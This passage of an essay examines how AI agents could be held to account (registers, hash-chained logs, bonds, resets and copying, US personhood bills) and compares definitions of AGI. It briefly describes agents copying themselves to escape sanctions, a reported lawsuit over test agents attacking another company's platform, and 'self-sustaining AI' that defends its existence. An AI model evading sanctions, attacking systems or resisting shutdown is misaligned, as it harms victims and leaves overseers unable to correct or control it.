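Belrose also points out that history often separates the real from the fake, as with banknotes and signatures. The same is true of promises, since a promise to pay binds only whoever made it. But these examples don't support the claim that something copyable can't have a history of its own. If a forger made a perfect copy of a banknote, the original would still be the only one that came from the central bank. Belrose could reply that people impose an identity on a banknote, whereas an organism's identity comes from its own growth. That difference may matter for consciousness, but an imposed identity is often enough for accountability, as it is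 for companies, which get theirs from a register. A reset also changes only the agent. The customer still remembers the promise and may already have bought another kettle because of it.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think imposed identities are enough to hold AI systems to account. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers and can take apart. A society could, for example, make an AI agent liable for damages without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. One of their models is the ship, which a court can arrest under maritime law and sell to pay for harm it caused. The law allows this because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The court can do this without believing anything about the ship's inner life, as long as the ship is what they call addressable, meaning that it has a stable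 name and that claims and penalties can reach it.

Their hardest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and outlives its owner. If such an agent ran the kettle shop, the customer would have nobody to sue unless she could sue the agent. Leibo and colleagues consider a simpler rule requiring every agent to have a responsible human or company, but reject it for two reasons. An owner might escape liability by claiming they couldn't foresee what the agent would do, and some agents will have no identifiable owner. The first reason is weak, because legislators can remove that excuse without giving the agent any legal status. The second is better, but it applies mainly to owners who were anonymous from the start, since a dead owner usually leaves an estate that inherits the shop and its debts.

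One can agree with Belrose about what software is and still want to register it as a debtor. But as Belrose has noticed, software, unlike a ship, can be copied overnight. For an agent to be addressable, institutions have to restore what copying and resetting take away.

### A name and a record

People find it hard to escape their pasts because they can't easily change their fingerprints or everyone they know. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty identity friction. AI agents have very little of it, since an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials. The owners of failed businesses sometimes similarly open a "phoenix company", which carries on the trade without the old debts. Copying can cause confusion even when no agent is trying to escape a sanction, because two copies under one name can make incompatible promises.

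The usual remedy is a register. A registrar would check who operates an agent, record a digital fingerprint of its code and issue a certificate that the agent must hold to trade. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to design a register. An individualist register gives each agent a permanent identifier. An agent that does wrong may lose its certificate or deposit, while similar agents carry on. This suits people, who differ from one another, but works badly for copies. If the fault is in the model, or in instructions that all the shop's agents share, the remaining agents will keep making the same mistake.

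A relational register identifies an agent by its place among others, such as who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. After a failure, investigators ask which of these relationships broke down, and the agent's supervisors and successors may face penalties or closer monitoring. In the kettle case, they would probably identify whoever scheduled a reset without saving the week's promises, who is mostly at fault. The disadvantage is that some agents and their operators would face these consequences for failures they had no part in.

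Both designs must allow for the model being replaced. An upgrade changes the fingerprint of the agent's code and may change how it treats customers, because different models respond differently to the same chat history. If the register then counted the upgraded agent as a new one, every upgrade would cancel its debts. The registration number should therefore stay with the agent's role and obligations, as a company's does when its staff change. The fingerprint can still be used to identify which version made a promise.

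An agent's name is of little use without a record of what the agent has done. The agent's own notes are not enough, because a reset can erase them and because they belong to the shop, which saves $60 if the promise disappears. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

A protected log would be more reliable. In one common design, the software computes a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. Altering Monday's promise would change Monday's code and every later one. If the shop sends its newest code to an outside registrar each evening, it can't rewrite an earlier day without creating a mismatch with the registrar's copy. The shop could also send the customer a digitally signed copy of each promise, and Tuesday's agent could check the signature at once, even if it had forgotten the promise.

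A shop can still leave out an entry, but a rule used by the Civil Resolution Tribunal would help. When a party doesn't produce relevant evidence and has no good explanation, the adjudicator may assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. Rivers applied this rule to the price of the bereavement fare, and a court could apply it to missing chat logs.

Privacy is a reason to keep fewer records. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would restrict how companies use chat logs and generally bar them from keeping the logs for more than two years. This is sensible because people tell chatbots very private things, but if a shop's chatbot promised to repair a kettle for five years, the promise would outlast the record of it. The shop could keep a record of the promise and delete the rest of the conversation.

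### Something to lose

The customer also needs a source of money for her refund. Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for an enslaved person to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. They suggest that AI agents could similarly be required to hold registered capital or insurance. If an outside party held a $5,000 bond for the kettle agent, the customer could claim her refund from it even if the agent had been reset or a different copy was running.

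Copying is a more serious threat to this arrangement. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an analysis by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. AI entities with limited liability would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business into many, each with very little money. Many of these entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could lead them all to cause harm at once.

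Suppose 1,000 shop agents each have a bond of $1,000, and a faulty update makes each one promise 50 refunds of $60 that the shops can't pay. The customers are owed $3 million (1,000 × 50 × $60), but the bonds total $1 million. Pooling the bonds doesn't help, because pooling works when only a few members have losses, and here every agent has losses at once.

Ordinary capital rules can miss this kind of failure. One insurance standard requires a company to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over a year, which allows about one failure in 200 years. If a shared defect is rarer than that, a company may meet the standard without holding capital for it, and so gains almost nothing by making the defect rarer still. Zucca would add up the liabilities of all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold enough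 capital to cover that liability. He thinks developers should be liable for all the harm their defects cause when nobody can observe their safety work.

This exposes a gap in the proposal by Leibo and colleagues, which assumes that the few companies that train the underlying models are already accountable and concentrates on the agents. According to Legal Theory Blog, Zucca finds that developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their products. If he is right, a bond on each agent puts pressure on the agents when it should be on the developers.

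Agents can lose privileges as well as money, such as access to computing power or permission to trade on a marketplace. The marketplace could also publish how many promises each agent has kept. But a bad reputation matters only if it is hard to shed, so new agents would need a period of probation or would have to inherit their operator's record, although this would put some burden on honest newcomers too.

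### Changing after a sanction

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property would make it possible to deter them. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that an agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these gives it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it can feel fear. The article also says that more work is needed to find out when such incentives would change an AI system's behaviour.

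Resets make it harder to hold a system to account. Suppose a court takes $60 from the kettle agent's account on Wednesday, and on Thursday the shop restores last week's version of the agent. The account is smaller, but the agent is as it was before the first promise. The threat of a penalty could still work if the agent read about it every morning, since deterrence depends on what an agent expects rather than what it remembers. But the agent can learn from a particular penalty only if some trace of it survives the reset.

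Copying can also make correction much more effective. If the shop instructs its agents to record every promise and search the record before refusing a refund, every copy can follow the rule from the next day. Disciplining one shop assistant doesn't improve the others nearly as quickly. When the shop changes to a new model, it can replay old disputes, including the one about the kettle, to check whether the new model handles them properly. The shop makes these corrections, though. The penalty worked because it gave the shop a reason to change the agent, even if the agent didn't care about the $60.

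### What the law does now

American law doesn't recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties, so the customer would have to sue the shop. AI Frontiers reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves it for corporations. Tennessee's law dates from April 2026 and, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the legal meaning of "person". These laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

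Other proposals concern who should be held responsible instead of the AI system. The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and developers could be liable for defects. In some circumstances, a victim could also pursue a parent company that had deliberately left an AI subsidiary too poor to pay, which is close to Zucca's worry about splitting. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator is introducing a measure to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as consumer products, and a provider could be liable for harm to a user even if it had taken all reasonable care, whereas Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless. The bill was still in committee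 in mid-November.

Delaware is considering the opposite approach. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed type of company through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial. If the kettle shop were such a company, it would still owe the refund on Tuesday, however often its agent had been reset. Because software would run it, the company could also test whether a firm needs people with feelings behind it to be responsible. The plan was still a proposal on 19 November, when Quinn (2026) explained it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee had asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026).

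Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose companies of this kind because they expect almost any rights for AI to lead to more, until people lose power to machines. They want humans to stay in control of AI systems, and every system to be registered and its decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use a system to avoid responsibility. Leibo and colleagues also want registers, but for a different purpose, which is to let courts sanction the agent itself. A state could therefore set up a register now and decide later whether an agent should be liable.

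California is trying to hold a developer responsible for what its AI agents did. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI after agents the company was testing attacked another company's platform. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It wants court orders, repayment, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law.

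California accuses OpenAI of monitoring its experiments badly and misleading the public about safety. These allegations have yet to be tested in court. Because they concern the company's conduct, the state can pursue them without settling which copy of an agent did what, or whether any copy was to blame.

### The agent, its owner and a body

In all the existing law described here, a person or company answers for the agent. With a good log, the kettle agent could do much of this itself by finding the promise, explaining it, apologising, sending the money and recording a correction. But the shop decides whether to keep the log, fund the bond and restore the backup, so the agent can answer for what it did on Monday only if the shop lets it. A human assistant would still know she had made the promise even if her employer told her to forget it.

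A registered agent with its own money would be answerable in the narrower sense that people could collect from it without having to find someone else to pay. A ship is liable in this sense too, though it can't explain anything. The kettle agent can discuss the promise but has no money to pay with. An agent that could both discuss its promises and pay, and that its operator couldn't secretly reset, would be about as answerable as a company. Collecting $60 from it wouldn't show that it deserved blame or suffered from the loss.

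A robot body would help a little. The customer could point to the robot that had made the promise, and a court could seize it as it would a ship. But the shop could still erase the robot's memory overnight or load a copy of its software into another robot, and the same machine would then deny having made the promise. A living body would help more, because nobody can restore a human shop assistant to last week's version. This helps the customer only because it makes the promise harder to erase. A signed copy in her inbox would do that as well, even if the shop had replaced both the agent and the robot by the time she complained.

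## What each view implies for the definition of AGI

The usual definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so a bond, a permanent name and a signed record of its promises would make the kettle agent easier to hold to account without bringing it closer to being an AGI. The definitions differ in which abilities they count, so the same system can be an AGI by one definition and not by another.

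*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence, rather than AGI, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a formula for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The coffee test consists of a single task, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

More recent proposals include scales for comparing AI systems with human adults. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores ten abilities against the standard of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress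 Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also lists ten abilities, called faculties, and proposes testing AI systems against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

| Definition | Physical skill | Social ability | Long-term memory | Stakes | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Where an environment rewards it | Where an environment rewards it | Where earlier events affect later rewards | Only a reward to maximise | No |
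| OpenAI's charter | If most valuable work needs it | If most valuable work needs it | If most valuable work needs it | No | No |
| Coffee test | Yes | Very little | No | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Adds to generality, but not required | Yes | Not named, but the system must learn new skills | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes, spread over several abilities | Yes, two of the ten abilities | No | No |
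| Burnell and colleagues | Motor control, as one kind of output | Yes, one of the ten faculties | Yes, one of the ten faculties | No | No |

The table's last two columns are almost empty. Whether a definition of AGI should mention stakes, accountability or a body depends on the sense in which intelligence requires them. A developmental requirement doesn't belong in the definition, because it concerns how a system becomes intelligent, and an evidential requirement belongs in the test. Only people who defend a constitutive requirement have a reason to rewrite the definition. Enactivists would reject every row of the table, including the coffee test, because they think only living things can be intelligent, and a robot that makes coffee needn't be alive.

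The reasons for leaving out physical skill are thinner than one might expect. Morris and colleagues allow that some knowledge may turn out to need bodily experience, and they remark that robots lag behind other AI. This recalls Mitchell's account of how the body dropped out of the definition in the first place. The lag is a reason to expect software to reach human level sooner, but it doesn't show that physical skill is no part of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. The psychological theory they start from draws no such line. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad human abilities includes smell, touch, awareness of one's own movements and motor coordination, and the AGI definition drops six physical or sensory abilities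 from it. (McGrew is one of the definition's co-authors, so presumably he didn't object.)

Even the coffee test has a version that a system can pass without a body. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes Gary Marcus's proposal that a single system should manage at least three of five tasks: cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The last four don't require a body, and any three of them would be enough to pass.

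### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's definition is the most abstract of the six:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>–*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

Here *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, *μ*, is a similar rule for the observation and the reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives. *E* is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in *E*, each multiplied by 2<sup>–*K*(*μ*)</sup>.

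Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 6 bits and weights of 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.103. An agent that expects 0.2 in the simpler environment and the maximum of 1 in the other scores only about 0.041.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they think intelligent agents prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated rule also fits and gives 58. An agent with the same preference will do well on average if simple environments get the most weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions led to rewards in which situations would score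 higher.

The formula doesn't require a body, only some way for the agent to send and receive signals, such as a keyboard or a pair of hands. Other people can be part of the environment, and Legg and Hutter count culture as part of it too. One environment might contain a neighbour who rewards the agent only if it returned last month's favour, so social skill and memory can both raise the score. But a neighbour who remembers and gets angry presumably takes a very long program to describe, so the formula would give that environment very little weight. An agent that was very bad with people could therefore outscore one that was good with them but slightly worse at simple puzzles.

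Stakes fit this definition less well. An environment can stop giving rewards forever, or in effect blind the agent by sending only blank observations. But it can't damage the agent's rule for choosing actions, *π*, which stays fixed whatever happens. The definition therefore has no exact counterpart to the mortal agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, whose policies can break down.

The formula doesn't specify a human level either. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score especially well, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody can calculate an exact score for anyone, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. The definition shows that one can describe general intelligence precisely without mentioning bodies or people, but a buyer, forecaster or court can't use it to decide whether a particular system is an AGI.

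### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that people could use. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. They weighted ten abilities equally in a total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
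|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The definition's website gives scores only for these two models, which are several generations old. Newer models would surely score higher on reasoning and vision, but their scores for memory storage would depend heavily on what the examiner accepts as memory.

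Storage means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it. The sample questions test whether the system remembers the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday, or the items on a shopping list. Hendrycks and colleagues found no appreciable storage ability in either model, since each had to learn the context afresh in every interaction. Developers work around this with long context windows and searchable documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and don't accept them as a substitute for a memory that learns from experience.

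That is a judgement about how memory works, which is hard to check with a test made of questions. An assistant with a well-kept file could produce the name and the shopping list, and so could a person with amnesia who kept a good diary. Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that a test of memory may then become a test of search, so they want the people in the comparison to have the same tools. An agent with good notes could therefore score close to zero for storage under the first approach and respectably under the second.

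The taxonomy also includes prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. Luna lacked this in San Francisco. It could find its attendance policy when someone told it to look, so a quiz about the policy would not have revealed the problem.

Adding up the scores also lets strength in one area make up for a missing ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage still earns nine points towards AGI for its speed. To address this, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that one very low score pulls down sharply, such as the geometric mean. In working memory, GPT-5 scored 100 for text, 50 for combining senses, 25 for vision and 0 for sound. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, while the geometric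 mean is 1.9.

That correction goes too far. A mathematician blind from birth would score zero for visual processing and so almost zero overall, a verdict nobody would accept. People often make up for a missing ability with others, and machines may do so too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, since a system could reach 90% with no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten scores separately.

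### Is the engineering consultant an AGI?

This example assumes that the engineering consultant is as good at other desk work as it is at engineering. Otherwise it would be a specialist, and there would be little reason to ask whether it counts as AGI.

Legg and Hutter's formula would presumably give the consultant a high score, but it doesn't determine whether the consultant is an AGI. For Morris and colleagues, it is at least a competent AGI, and perhaps an expert one, provided that it can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help. Its lack of a body makes no difference to them. If Hendrycks and colleagues refused to count its file of notes as memory, they would give it at most 90%, so it would not be an AGI. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. The consultant has such a weakness if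 a client returns in spring and it has lost track of what happened in the autumn. They also list motor control, but leave open how much a system without a body should be marked down for lacking it. The consultant fails the coffee test because it has no body.

The definition in OpenAI's charter is the hardest to apply. Senior engineers sign the consultant's reports without changes, which suggests that the consultant matches them but not that it outperforms them. "Most economically valuable work" might also include building, nursing and farming. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but the wording doesn't exclude it.

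If the consultant starts using its notes reliably, it may satisfy Burnell and colleagues on memory. Whether it satisfies Hendrycks and colleagues depends on how literally to take what they wrote about workarounds. If it also gets a robot body that can cope with unfamiliar kitchens, it passes the coffee test. Adding a bond and a permanent name doesn't change its result in any row, though a client might care more about these than about the coffee test.

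Similar differences affect verdicts on real systems. Chen and colleagues, who use what individual people can do as their standard, concluded early in 2026 that LLMs had general intelligence. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI had reached "emerging" but not "competent" AGI on DeepMind's levels, even in their 2025 update. He defends comparing AI with skilled people by arguing that employers don't fill jobs with people picked at random. That is a good reason if the question is about work, but an ordinary adult who would make a poor surgeon or translator still has general intelligence.

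### Objections to a single threshold

Some critics think we shouldn't look for a single line between AGI and other AI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) argue that people who define AGI make social and political choices but present them as technical ones. One of their examples is Morris and colleagues, who wanted a neutral common language for comparing models. Morris and colleagues say that test tasks should be ones that people value, which raises the question of which people. They would also include internal processes in the definition once researchers can measure them, so what counts as AGI depends partly on what is easy to measure.

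Definitions of AGI can leave out parts of caring for a frail parent, which takes lifting, patience and a memory of how last week went. The charter counts this work only if it has economic value, which people easily overlook when nobody is paid for it. Hendrycks and colleagues count the memory but not the lifting. There is a reason for each omission, but together they exclude much more of a carer's job than an accountant's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to take part in decisions about what to include. Their criticism doesn't show that we should do without definitions, since the law would be hard to apply without definitions of "adult" and "employee", which also rest on contestable choices.

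The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that reaching AGI would matter much. Their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone" contrasts it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked at its first test and affected the war immediately. They argue that if we define AGI by ability, its economic effects will take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. If we define it by its effects, we will recognise it only in hindsight.

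They may underrate how quickly some fields can change, since a proof doesn't require a factory or regulatory approval. But Hendrycks and colleagues unintentionally give them some support by listing dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer a pandemic pathogen, and another could carry out all of AI research without people. A government would want to know about either immediately, regardless of its AGI score. OpenAI also seems to be putting less weight on the term AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus more on the present than the company's 2018 charter did.

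Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, objects to the threshold for a different reason in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and sorts them into levels of description. Causal reasoning is computational, embodiment is biological, cultural transmission is evolutionary, and the ability to work within institutions is at the top. One constraint is a continuous identity, which he contrasts with a system that people can copy and reset. He argues that no level reduces to another, so progress at one is not in itself progress at the others. He concludes that neither a single design advance nor larger models alone can produce AGI.

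His argument extends one by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about multiple realisability, the idea that the same kind of thing can exist in different materials. Money can be coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's computer, so the laws of physics contain no category for money, and economists need their own vocabulary. A change at one level can still cause a change at another, as when a printing press produces money by working on paper and ink. In the same way, one method of training might improve causal reasoning, planning and social understanding together, even if nobody could define any of them in terms of the others. Training on text seems to have done something like this already.

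Multiple realisability may even favour the software view. If an ability to work within institutions can exist in different materials, as money does, Bakshi needs a further reason to think software can't have it. He can't appeal to software's lack of a body, since he admits that the evidence doesn't support the strong claim that general intelligence requires one. His working definition doesn't specify a material either, and he keeps a constraint only if a system without it would fail in some class of domains. Those failures would show up in performance, so most of the constraints on his list could be turned into tests. Unlike many critics of AGI, he also makes five predictions and says what would refute each one.

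A milder proposal keeps the idea of AGI but adds more levels of generality. Morris and colleagues define five levels of performance above "no AI" but only two of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality instead.

### One definition, a profile or two terms

A purely cognitive definition can give everyone the same thing to look for, which forecasters need, but only if people also agree on whom the system has to match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions. Some forecasters mean a system that matches a well-educated adult, and others mean one that equals the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Two forecasters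 who expect the same progress could therefore give dates many years apart.

An unclear threshold is worse in a contract, because each side stands to gain or lose money depending on how it is read. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profit, but as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which left the panel to decide what AGI meant. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reports that an amended agreement has since made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive through 2032, a date lawyers can apply without deciding what counts as AGI.

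Unclear definitions of AGI cause the most trouble in public claims. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises both men. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but he turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Someone who heard only Huang's claim might reasonably have thought that the system could also do physical work, such as fixing a tap.

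A profile of separate scores would avoid many of these misunderstandings. Forecasters could predict when an AI system will pass the median adult in social cognition, or when a robot will be able to cook in most kitchens, and later check their predictions. A firm hiring the consultant could require it to meet 95% of its commitments with deadlines over a six-month trial. The existing profiles would need extra rows for physical skill and for keeping commitments over months. They don't need a row for stakes, because stakes are a condition and not an ability. If having something to lose makes an agent more reliable in its sixth month, its score for keeping commitments will be higher.

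Profiles have drawbacks. Burnell and colleagues have published only hypothetical ones, and they say that much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition still lacks good tests. A company can advertise its best score and omit the rest. Journalists will want a single number, and someone will average the scores to produce one.

The remaining option is to use "general intelligence" for abilities and a separate term, such as "full social participation", for having a lasting identity and commitments that others can enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction by defining two other terms separately from AGI. "Self-sustaining AI" can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "replacement AI" can take over nearly all human work, including physical tasks.

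If intelligence and participation had separate terms, a forecast about participation would depend on legislators as much as on engineers, since Idaho has ruled out legal personhood for AI and Delaware may let AI agents run companies. A contract could specify who pays for the consultant's mistakes without mentioning AGI. A company could announce a general intelligence without implying that the system could answer for its own mistakes. Enactivists and Haugeland's defenders would correctly object that this lets their opponents define "intelligence", but they could still argue that the systems the word describes lack understanding or care.

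Developers might move difficult abilities into the second term to make the first easier to reach. Keeping a promise is partly an ability, which belongs in the profile, and only the promise's binding force belongs under participation. On this description, the consultant has high scores for most desk work, a low one for keeping track of clients, none for physical skill and no standing of its own. The firm could use this description to decide whether to hire it and which engineer should sign the drawings.
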